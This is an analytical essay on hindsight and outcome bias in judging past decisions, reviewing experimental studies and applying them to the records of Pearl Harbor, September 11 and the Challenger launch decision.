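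In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff reports that the bias has been found in many settings, and that researchers in other disciplines have implicated it in clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation, the law and safety engineering. He is reviewing a field he founded and says he chose studies he especially likes, so his article is better evidence for the range of the bias than for its size.

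### Rating a decision by its result

Participants in all these experiments estimate how likely something was. A reviewer usually also has to judge whether the people in charge decided well, and outcome bias distorts that judgement.

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). A heart operation with an 8% death rate appeared once with a patient who survived and once with one who died. When a physician had chosen the operation, the decision's average rating was 0.85 if it succeeded and −0.05 if it failed. Each student rated both versions, which were spaced apart in the list, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Even so, the students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version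 higher in only 9%.

Volunteers might suspect that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something. To avoid this problem, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with money and a fair roulette wheel, whose result nobody could know in advance. A man could take $200 or gamble on an 80% chance of $300 and otherwise nothing. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

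One of their medical cases is relevant to audits. A woman has a 5% chance of a cancer that is easier to treat if doctors catch it early. She and her physician agree to treat her immediately only if the chance reaches 20%. An X-ray detects 80% of such cancers but gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 women like her, 50 have the cancer and 40 of them test positive, as do 190 of the 950 healthy women. A positive result therefore raises her chance of cancer to only 40 in 230, or about 17%. Neither result would lead to immediate treatment, so the X-ray is not worth its cost and risk.

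Students gave the physician positive ratings for ordering the X-ray, even though its result could not have changed the plan. The ratings averaged 16.8 if the woman turned out not to have cancer and 11.2 if she did. Students rated skipping the X-ray at −1.0 if she was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. The 29 students in a later experiment also preferred checking, but they blamed the physician for skipping the X-ray almost as much when the woman was healthy (−10.5) as when she had cancer (−11.0). An inquiry that faults an organisation for not running an audit should ask whether any result of the audit would have changed the plan, which the students apparently didn't ask about the X-ray.

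### A larger test, and a different view of what is fair

The earlier heart-operation experiment had only 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it online with 692 people and published their plan beforehand. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating. When a physician had decided to operate, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The effect sizes were 1.10 and 0.77 respectively, two to three times the average for hindsight bias.

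Even after the patient's death, the average rating was above zero, so on the whole people still thought the decision had been correct. Their approval had fallen from fairly strong to weak. An inquiry with a similar shift might call a decision questionable when it would otherwise have called it sound.

The larger sample also changes the explanation for outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked their last eight participants whether outcomes ought to count in rating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher. On this evidence, outcome bias seems to be a mistake by people's own standards.

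Aiyer and colleagues asked all their participants a similar question. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 means that outcomes should definitely count, and only 44 people answered below the midpoint. Those 44 still rated successful decisions higher, with an effect of 0.64, but the group was so small that the margin of error is wide (0.21 to 1.08). The bias that Baron and Hershey described seems to exist even in people who reject it. But most people in the larger study thought that results were a fair basis for judging a decision, so reminding them to ignore results would mean asking them to adopt a principle they don't hold.

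### Two effects that can act separately

Baron and Hershey thought that outcomes affect people's judgments of decisions partly through hindsight bias and partly directly. Through hindsight bias, people blame a surgeon for a patient's death because, looking back, the death seems to have been foreseeable. If outcomes worked only in this way, showing people the true odds would remove the blame.

Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, distinguish between whether a person learns that an outcome was good or bad and how foreseeable it then seems. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, they asked 282 people, 123 in Britain and 159 in Germany, how successful the Games had been and how foreseeable that result was. Participants also rated the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London.

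People who rated the Games as more successful also rated the decision more highly, by about 0.6 points for each extra point on four-point scales, whether or not they had found the result foreseeable. Foreseeability had a separate, smaller link with ratings of the decision, of 0.15 in Britain and 0.23 in Germany. The indirect effect, in which a good result seems more predictable and therefore makes the decision look better, was close to zero in both countries.

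If that holds for disasters, a reviewer who carefully reconstructs the odds has solved only part of the problem.

Blank and colleagues could not randomly assign people to good and bad Olympics. Someone who had always liked the idea of London might praise both the decision and the Games, which would link the two ratings without any bias. They also note that the word "decision" is ambiguous. A diner who says that having the fish was a good decision means that the fish was delicious, not that they chose it carefully. Three of the study's four questions about the committee concerned the process, such as its fairness, and the fourth asked whether the decision was good overall. Answers to the three process questions clustered together, separately from answers to the fourth. Some of the outcome bias in other experiments may therefore come from participants who took a question about the decision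 to be about its result. Inquiries could avoid the confusion by asking separately how well the council gathered and weighed its information and whether the town would now choose differently.

### Coaches after a close game

Unlike students rating imaginary surgeons, professional basketball coaches have something to lose by being wrong, and they get feedback several times a week. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, studied how coaches in the NBA, the American professional league, change their strategy after wins and losses. A team that loses by a point has played about as well as one that wins by a point, so a coach learns almost nothing about the team from which side of a close game it ended up on. Coaches still changed their strategy more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins. They did so even when their team had been expected to lose, or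 when it lost because of things beyond its control.

In *The Blame Game*, an article for the magazine Behavioral Scientist, Price reports from data on more than 20,000 games that coaches were 17% more likely to change the starting line-up for the next game after a close loss than after a close win. The figure is relative, so if coaches changed the line-up after 30% of close wins, they would change it after about 35% of close losses. A 2023 replication in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* also found that coaches change the line-up more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins.

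Coaches who change their line-ups after a loss may partly be responding sensibly to their bosses' bias. Price thinks the bosses judge by results too, and a coach who expects blame for a loss has a reason to be seen changing something. The line-up data don't show whether a coach misread the loss or wanted to avoid the owner's blame.

The coaches who narrowly won are at least as relevant to preparedness, because they kept a strategy that had come within a point of losing. A flood authority whose wall held with five centimetres to spare has about as much reason to review its assumptions as a neighbour whose wall was five centimetres too low. If authorities behave like coaches, only the neighbour will hold a review.

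### A flood put before a jury

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) built an experiment around a preparedness decision. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a 30-minute recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city had no operator on the bridge in winter, when the river usually froze. An operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris began to pile up under it and hold back the water. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

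Some students watched a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire the operator. Others watched a trial held after the city had decided against an operator, a barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter, and the flood had damaged a bakery. These students had to decide whether the flood had been likely enough, on the information available when the city made its choice, for the city to be responsible. The witnesses gave practically the same evidence in both versions.

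At the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable for not having one.

The evidence in both versions included a memorandum in which the city's own disaster commission described several hazards of the new bridge, including car accidents, boat collisions and flooding. The commission recommended that the city consider having an operator for the winter. Three-quarters of the students who read the memorandum without knowing about the flood thought the city could reasonably reject the recommendation, although after a flood such a memorandum looks like an ignored warning.

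The testimony gives some reason to think that the planning group was right. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and never as high as the new bridge. One retired dock inspector said that boats had broken loose four or five times in his 40 years of service, but he could not recall the particular occasions. However, Kamin and Rachlinski do not rule out that the planning group was too relaxed, since people may underestimate the chance of things that have not happened yet.

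Even the jurors who blamed the city put the annual chance of a flood at only 18% on average, close to the 16% given by the planners who wanted the operator. Jurors who didn't blame the city and planners who didn't want the operator both gave about 7%. Knowing about the flood pushed more people's estimates above the 10% threshold without making them extreme. A modest shift in judged probability can therefore change many verdicts when the law or a budget sets a cut-off near the middle of people's estimates. Kamin and Rachlinski say they can't exclude the possibility that some students chose a verdict first and then picked a number to fit it.

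The samples were small. Each of the 25 planners counts for four percentage points, so the gap between 24% and 57% could be much narrower or wider in a larger study. The students also decided alone and heard nothing about the burden of proof. Part of the gap could come from the trial setting, which encourages people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not.

### People who judge for a living

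Knowing the outcome can bias professionals too, though experienced judges may be less susceptible than undergraduates. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability*, asked professionals, including judges and lawyers, to evaluate the conduct of a company's directors. Those who knew of the bad outcome considered it more foreseeable, and the directors more negligent, than those who did not.

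Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons appraising surgical cases, physicians assessing a diagnosis and nurses evaluating employees. Casper, Benedict and Perry (1989) ran an experiment on police searches with students and adults called for jury duty. Both groups were more sympathetic to a man suing the police over an illegal search when the search had found nothing than when it had turned up evidence against him, although what a search finds has no bearing on whether it was legal.

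Experience can still help. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that the size of the bias depends on how familiar people are with the task, and an accident investigator's knowledge of pumps or bridges helps in reconstructing what an engineer could have seen. But professional training does not in itself teach people to ignore outcomes. A surgeon who reviews colleagues' cases normally learns how each patient fared, and so gets little practice at judging without that knowledge.

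### From one page to an archive

A public inquiry has more time and documents than the participants in any of these experiments. Fischhoff's students spent 20 to 30 minutes on a page of text, whereas an inquiry may spend months on thousands of files and hear from the people who made the decisions. The experiments do not show whether this makes the bias smaller or larger.

There are reasons to expect hindsight bias to be smaller in an inquiry than in the experiment. The students had to imagine not knowing the outcome, while an inquiry can read what people wrote before they knew it. If a risk assessment written before the flood put its chance at one in 200, it is difficult to claim that everybody had expected it. Lawyers for the council will also press the inquiry to consider evidence that a flood was unlikely.

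More material also makes it easier for a biased reader to find support, and an investigator with 10,000 pages will almost certainly find a passage that fits the disaster. In Fischhoff's first experiment, students who knew the ending said they relied less on the passage and more on outside knowledge than the uninformed students did. In the third, those who knew the ending offered more reasons for their answers. He suggests that knowing what happened may make it easier to find reasons and to accept them.

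Laboratory experiments also leave out the selection of evidence, a step at which much of the bias could arise. The experimenter chooses the facts and gives everyone the same ones. In an inquiry, people who know the outcome decide which files to request, whom to interview and what to put in the report, so even a careful, unbiased reader would see mainly what the investigators thought relevant. Vignette studies hold this selection fixed and therefore cannot measure its effect. The ratings for the sentence about the cautious British officers suggest only the direction in which the selection would go.

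An inquiry also has no equivalent of Kamin and Rachlinski's planning group, which saw the same evidence as their jurors but was not told of a flood. Without that comparison, a finding that the danger was foreseeable might be biased or correct. The average size of the bias in a laboratory does not show which, so subtracting ten percentage points would not correct an inquiry's conclusions. Inquiries also reach their findings in groups, and in 1995 Kamin and Rachlinski could find no research on how discussion affects hindsight bias.

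### What helps

Warning people about the bias does not seem to help. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge told half of the jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways in which the event might have gone differently or not happened. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine a winter without a flood, in which the city paid somebody to sit in a booth every hour of every day. Fourteen of these 25 jurors (56%) held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 (58%) who heard no warning.

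They report that other researchers had no more success asking people to try harder, making the task personally relevant or paying for unbiased answers. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* also concludes that warnings have no discernible effect on the bias.

Some studies did reduce the bias, and Kamin and Rachlinski noticed that these required more of participants than the Duluth study did. Arkes and colleagues (1988) made participants state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, and Davies (1987) made them list facts that supported various outcomes. The Duluth jurors only had to think about alternatives, and they may not have done so. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form on which jurors have to write the alternatives down. For the flooded town, a reviewer would have to use the files to write down how the substation might have stayed dry and which of the engineer's other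 warnings might have come true first.

The evidence for this remedy is limited. Guilbault and colleagues found that, across the literature, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects than other studies. They grouped every kind of attempt together, so ineffective warnings could have masked a method that works. Kamin and Rachlinski are more hopeful but still say that no known technique removes the bias completely. In his review, Fischhoff says only that helping people reconstruct past perspectives might help.

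Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking for a verdict. An inquiry could do something similar by describing the council's reasoning, including the costs it was weighing, before it describes the flood.

Keeping the outcome from whoever is judging the decision is more reliable. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal by Wexler and Schopp (1989) to split a trial in two, so that the jurors who decide on negligence do not learn how things turned out. They think this may be the only way to eliminate the bias entirely, but that it would be enormously difficult, since jurors can infer from the lawsuit that an accident happened. Reviewers of a small flood could hide the outcome better by sending the plan and the memos, with names removed and nothing dated after the decision, to engineers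 in another country. This is no longer possible for Fukushima or Challenger, because any engineer competent to judge the file would recognise it.

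## What the files show: Pearl Harbor, September 11 and Challenger

Knowing how a disaster ended can influence which documents reviewers read, but it cannot change what people wrote beforehand, when they did not know the outcome. American inquiries have published large parts of the record for Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks and the loss of Challenger. These are enough to ask of each disaster whether the failed assumption was visible and disputed on record, whether the dispute stood out from other warnings, and whether an affordable action would have helped.

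### Pearl Harbor

Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. American commanders expected a war, but they assumed it would begin thousands of miles further west. People had disputed that assumption in writing. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, wrote to the Secretary of War that Japan might start a war with a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, and he put air attack first on his list of dangers. In the same month the ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, reported a rumour that Japan was planning such an attack. Naval intelligence forwarded the report to the fleet's commander with a note that it did not believe the rumour.

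The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), gave the best-known explanation of why such documents had so little effect. She used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for all the evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. In the summary by her publisher, Stanford University Press, several government agencies held pieces of the evidence, but some were lost among signals of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, bureaucracy slowed others, and secrecy rules kept the rest from being shared. The Navy's "war warning" of 27 November 1941 listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii.

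In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had translated the message by early October. In hindsight, it looks like a request for a target map. But Tokyo was also asking consulates in other ports about ships, and would have done so whether or not it planned an attack, so requests for ship movements were weak evidence of one. The division into areas was more unusual, and a suspicious reader might have followed it up, but some officers who read the message thought the areas were a way of shortening the reports.

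Other writers think the problem was a lack of good intelligence. The historian David Kahn argued in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that no intercepted message mentioned an attack on the base. The Japanese navy had not told the country's diplomats about its plan, so even the most careful reading of diplomatic telegrams could not have revealed it. Ariel Levite, in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had far better information and the Navy acted on it.

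Wohlstetter's view implies that a government should get better at sorting the intelligence it already has, while her critics' view implies that it should collect more. The record supports her on whether war was coming and her critics on where it would start. The 9/11 Commission wrote that the government had excellent intelligence that a Japanese attack was coming, but quoted a historian's remark that officials "were at a loss to know where the blow would fall". An audit could have listed Hawaii as a possible target, as Knox did, but nothing in the decoded telegrams would have justified ranking it first.

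The Navy did not have enough patrol planes in Hawaii to search the full circle of ocean every day. Spreading out the parked aircraft and keeping guns manned would have required much less. But the Army's commander had been warned about sabotage as well as attack, and he could not have heeded both warnings at once. He had parked his planes close together so that fewer guards could watch them, which made them an easier target for bombers.

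The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder", in a passage that SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argues that such failures recur because leaders dismiss correct estimates from analysts, who usually do detect the relevant evidence. An intelligence failure is therefore also a failure of policy. He considers some of the usual remedies impractical, because leaders have too little time, and others useful but a source of new problems. Worst-case analysis, for example, would have a navy keep its crews on alert at every base, and they would soon stop taking alerts seriously. Colleagues can discount the objections of an official devil's advocate because making them is the job.

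Betts's argument is a reason to expect less from any method that only produces more warnings. Even a perfect analyst has to choose when to warn. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell return to the Pearl Harbor case and model the choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more. Waiting makes the warning more reliable but leaves less time to act on it.

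### September 11

*Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report that weighs the government's performance, opens with the caution that hindsight is both a benefit and a handicap. The commissioners quote Wohlstetter's remark that it is "much easier after the event to sort the relevant from the irrelevant signals". Before judging anyone, they asked themselves whether insights that now seem obvious would have meant anything at the time.

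The answer depends partly on how many other warnings there were, and the available counts measure different things. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, an earlier chapter on the months before the attacks, counts the articles about Osama bin Laden in the President's Daily Brief, a short digest of the most important intelligence. The congressional Joint Inquiry of 2002 reviewed a similar digest for a wider group of officials, as well as intercepted communications. *Statement of Thomas J. Pickard* (2004) gives a figure from memory for the FBI, which Pickard led as acting director that summer. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, gave the widest estimate in his testimony to the commission.

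| Source of the count | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | Articles on bin Laden in the President's Daily Brief, 20 January to 10 September 2001 | More than 40 |
| Joint Inquiry | Articles mentioning Islamic extremists in the wider digest, June 2001 | 18 of 298 |
| Joint Inquiry | Intercepts suggesting a possibly imminent attack, May to July 2001 | At least 33 |
| Pickard | Threats the FBI received, January to September 2001 | Over 1,000 |
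| Clarke | Warnings of al Qaeda and other terrorist threats, no period given | Tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands |

The President's Daily Brief held six to eight articles a day. If it came out six days a week, it carried roughly 1,200 to 1,600 articles in that period, about 3% of them on bin Laden. The 6 August article, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", was the 36th of the year on bin Laden or al Qaeda and the first about a possible attack inside the United States.

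The government responded to the warnings mostly overseas, where most of them suggested an attack would come. In June it closed its embassy in Yemen and moved its Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain. It also worked with about 20 countries to disrupt groups linked to al Qaeda. Officials were particularly worried about 4 July, which passed quietly, and on 27 July Clarke reported that the surge in intelligence had stopped. The reports rarely specified a time, place, method or target, and the 9/11 Commission could not say for certain whether they concerned the September 11 plot. The Joint Inquiry records two intercepts from 10 September that suggested imminent terrorist activity. Nobody translated them until 12 September, and it is still unclear whether they referred to the attacks.

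Officials made two assumptions that the September 11 attacks proved wrong. One, which they held openly, was that an attack would happen abroad. The FBI qualified this assumption in its advisories, repeatedly adding that nobody could rule out an attack in the United States.

Another assumption before September 11 was that hijackers want to bargain. In August 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote a paper on the threat of a hijacking by bin Laden's followers that included a "suicide hijacking operation" among its scenarios. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners, and they called it an option of last resort. They had examined the assumption, though badly. Suicide attacks were by then a principal tactic of Middle Eastern terrorists. The CIA wrote no assessment of its own on how a hijacking might go.

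Clarke told the commission that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among many. The commissioners replied that the government had a way to sort such theories, because American intelligence agencies had developed methods for anticipating surprise attacks since Pearl Harbor. Analysts imagine how an enemy might strike, list the signs that would come before the most dangerous kinds of attack, collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences. The 9/11 Commission concluded that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". It found no evidence that the agencies regularly applied them to al Qaeda, except for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

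That finding does not rely on hindsight, because anyone could have checked it in 2000. The commission also says that analyzing aircraft as weapons would soon have led to the terrorists' main constraint, finding a suicide operative able to fly a large jet, and that flight training would then have become a sign to watch for. This is harder to accept, because an analyst in 2000 would also have been working on truck bombs, boats, embassies and assassinations, each with its own list of signs. Pickard gives an idea of how common flight training was. He understood that the United States had issued over 30,000 visas in 2001 to foreigners who wanted to learn aviation skills, and none of the 19 hijackers held one.

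A warning sign that fit fewer people might have worked better. In August 2001 a flight school in Minnesota contacted the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, who had paid in cash for training on large jets although he had never learned to fly. Few students can have fit that description. Officials briefed the head of the CIA on his arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the news changed nothing, because nobody had told its recipients what such a report might mean.

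The most specific warnings concerned two of the future hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. The CIA had tracked Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew he had an American visa. In March 2000 a cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The CIA did not put them on a watchlist until 24 August 2001. On 28 August an FBI analyst asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar. The request was marked "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond, until late September.

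Checking the names earlier would have taken almost no effort, but the commission doubts that watchlisting the two men would by itself have prevented the attacks, since neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to enter the country. Clarke likewise accepted that his policy advice would not have stopped the attacks even if adopted at once. Pickard goes further than the commission, saying that connecting the few known facts would not have shown what was coming and that the real failure was knowing so little about al Qaeda's intentions. He had his own conduct to defend, but he makes the same point that Wohlstetter's critics make about 1941.

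An FBI analyst working at the CIA found the cables about Mihdhar and Hazmi before the attacks, by rereading the old files on the Malaysia meeting, but the cables drew much of their attention later because the two men turned out to be hijackers. Nobody knows how many other travellers the CIA had tracked and lost in the same way. If the files held 500 similar cables about people who never did anything, the failure would look much more ordinary.

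### Nine years of objections to one joint

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces objections to this joint back to 1977. In a test that year, engineers found that ignition pressure made the joint open slightly, although the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but Marshall's engineers did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos that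 his superior, John Miller, signed. The first, in January 1978, called for a remedy to prevent hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The second, a year later, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to either memo.

In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for full-scale tests, including motor firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. The shuttle programme replied that existing tests met the intent of the request. That November NASA put the joint on its Critical Items List, which covers parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA classed the joint as having a working backup, although according to the entry the second O-ring might not seal once pressure had built up. It dropped the claim of a backup in December 1982.

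After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded one of the O-rings to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst erosion they would ever find on a main O-ring in this type of joint. Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next flight. In July 1985, after damage to a backup ring in a different joint, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved or waived the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

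The assumption that the joint would seal was visible for more than eight years, and engineers disputed it on record almost from the start. Only one of these early objections, a request for tests at 40°F, concerned cold weather, and only indirectly.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January NASA postponed the launch by a day because of crosswinds. At 2 p.m. the managers met again and discussed a forecast of temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. They considered how the cold would affect the water drains, the fire suppression system and the emergency showers, but nobody raised the O-rings. Half an hour later, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah who had heard the forecast, called his engineers together. They were "way below our data base", he recalled after the accident.

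Thiokol's engineers explained their concerns by telephone at 5:45 p.m. and again, with charts, at 8:45. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA's side did not accept this advice and asked for a reassessment. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, testified that the data were "not totally conclusive" but that there were signs of things going in the wrong direction, far outside the company's experience. After a private discussion, Thiokol's management reversed the recommendation over its engineers' continuing objections. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that it had been his decision not to pass the matter further up.

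The people on the call looked at the temperatures of the seven flights that had come back with damaged O-rings: 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Four were cool and three were warm, so the damage did not seem to depend much on temperature. The participants who saw no trend had selected on the outcome, as a commission does when it reads only disaster files. The Rogers Commission later published two plots, one with only the damaged flights and the other with every flight. The full record, below, covers the 23 of 24 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered.

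| Temperature at the joint | Damage | No damage | Total | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 | 19 | 16% |
| All flights | 7 | 16 | 23 | 30% |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cool and warm flights was chosen after looking at the data. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the case to show students what can happen when someone judges a trend from only part of the data.

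Reading only about disasters usually makes people overestimate a danger, but here the same mistake made a real danger look like chance.

*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, uses only data from before the accident to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. At 31°F, the temperature at launch, the estimate is at least 13%. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

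The estimate extends a trend to 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record, so the true figure could be quite different. It also benefits from hindsight in its choice of temperature as the variable to examine. Before the accident, temperature was one of several suspected causes, and it became urgent only when a very cold launch was forecast. Thiokol thought that holes in the putty protecting the O-rings had caused the erosion on the second flight, and tested new ways of applying it. The Rogers Commission thought the high-pressure leak test had contributed to the damage.

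The engineers had about six hours between Ebeling's meeting and the second call, and they had to calculate the joint temperature from the weather, so they may not have been able to assemble the full table that evening. But the coldest flight had taken place a year earlier, and engineers at Thiokol and Marshall had spent much of 1985 on the joint. They could have added the undamaged flights in one afternoon that year. They would not have needed modern methods to analyze the data either. In 1988, a committee of the National Academies applied a trend analysis to the same data to illustrate for NASA techniques that already existed.

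Even 2% is a high risk. At that risk per flight, the chance of losing at least one of the 24 earlier flights would have been 38%. Most of them launched at temperatures above 60°F, so the true chance was presumably lower, but 24 safe returns were weak evidence that the joint was safe.

### Concealed or accepted

The Rogers Commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed because the officials who made it did not know the history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol had first advised against launching. It thought they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol for failing to prevent a predictable accident, because they knew or should have known of the hazard and did not tell their superiors.

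The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years of studying the documents and interviews. She found that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure from the launch schedule. Each time an O-ring came back damaged, engineers and managers examined it, worked out how much more damage the joint could take, and recorded the risk as acceptable. They then judged the next flight against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She described the waivers, which look reckless in the commission's account, as a routine procedure that required a written justification.

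The commission's evidence supports much of this. The commission reported that when tests and flights confirmed the damage, NASA and Thiokol responded by increasing the amount they considered acceptable. The signals were also mixed, because after the erosion of November 1981, the next six flights whose boosters NASA recovered had no damage to this type of joint. An engineer who had accepted the first damaged ring would have felt that the decision was right for more than two years.

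Vaughan's account also casts doubt on the claim that better-informed officials would have stopped the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who argued against it, testified that he had taken his main chart for the call unchanged from a presentation in Washington. That presentation, an August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters, covered both the danger and the reasons for continuing to fly. Some people at headquarters therefore knew the history five months before the accident, and the flights continued, though these people had not heard the objection to the cold.

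The commission's evidence is stronger for the last weeks before the launch. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-rings and that the readiness review records showed this. The commission checked several inches of paperwork for the flight and found no mention of the O-rings. By then, managers could follow the reporting rules without keeping their superiors informed.

Each of the three possible histories of the town's flooded pumps was true of a different group in the Challenger case. The officials who cleared the launch didn't know that cold was an issue. The booster managers had accepted a worn joint, and the engineers in Utah objected and were overruled. Only the officials at the top had an unexamined assumption, and they might have found it by asking the people below them one more question.

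### Whether heeding such warnings would have grounded the shuttle

Yudkowsky's objection that saving Challenger would have meant heeding every equally severe warning has some merit when applied to the early memos. If NASA had refused to fly while an engineer's written objection to a critical part was unanswered, Miller's memos would have delayed the first launch in 1981. Nobody has counted how many other parts had a memo like his. The Critical Items List ranked parts by what would happen if they failed, and NASA did not present a method for setting priorities within it until 1987. After the accident, redesigning the joint and making other changes grounded the fleet for 32 months. Stopping that long for each of a dozen objections, one after another, would have grounded it for 32 years.

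Some of the other worries were also justified. The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell writes in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that in 1988 the head of NASA's mission-safety office and several astronauts told her they were concerned about the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat during reentry. In 2003 damage to the heat shield destroyed the shuttle Columbia. A reviewer in 1986 would have seen a memo about the heat shield as part of the noise surrounding the O-ring warnings.

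The warning on the night before the launch was different because Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, formally advised against launching and gave a temperature below which it did not want to fly. Vaughan reports that Thiokol's engineers had never before made such a recommendation. If NASA had always postponed a launch when Thiokol advised against it, it would have delayed one flight in 25. As with the plant's warnings, the value of such a warning depends on how rarely it comes when nothing is wrong.

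Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, also objected on the morning of the launch, concerned that ice on the pad made liftoff unsafe. As far as anyone knows, the ice had nothing to do with the accident, so this was a false alarm that seemed about as serious as the O-ring warning. But NASA could have heeded both warnings by waiting for a warmer day. That would have been a small burden, since it had just accepted a day's delay because of wind.

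The comparison is limited because one refusal in 25 flights is the rate under the old rules, and the archive can't show what the rate would be under a new rule. Engineers may have objected so seldom because an objection was a serious step that the customer was likely to contest. If every objection had automatically stopped a launch, they might have raised more of them over smaller doubts, or their managers might have discouraged them from raising any.

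### What the archives leave out

Dated documents can correct what people remember. Condoleezza Rice, the National Security Advisor in 2001, understood that the FBI had told its 56 field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists that summer. The FBI could find no such order, only a message from April that did not mention a threat within the United States. Two managers on the first Challenger call disagreed about what they had heard. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while Reinartz thought its engineers were only raising questions. Without the charts and the timeline, an inquiry would have had to choose between their accounts.

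The files can also show when an objection was made and who received it. They are less reliable evidence of who understood it, since Boisjoly's chart included both the danger and the case for flying. Many worries are also never written down. Ebeling's meeting is on record because the commission interviewed him afterwards.

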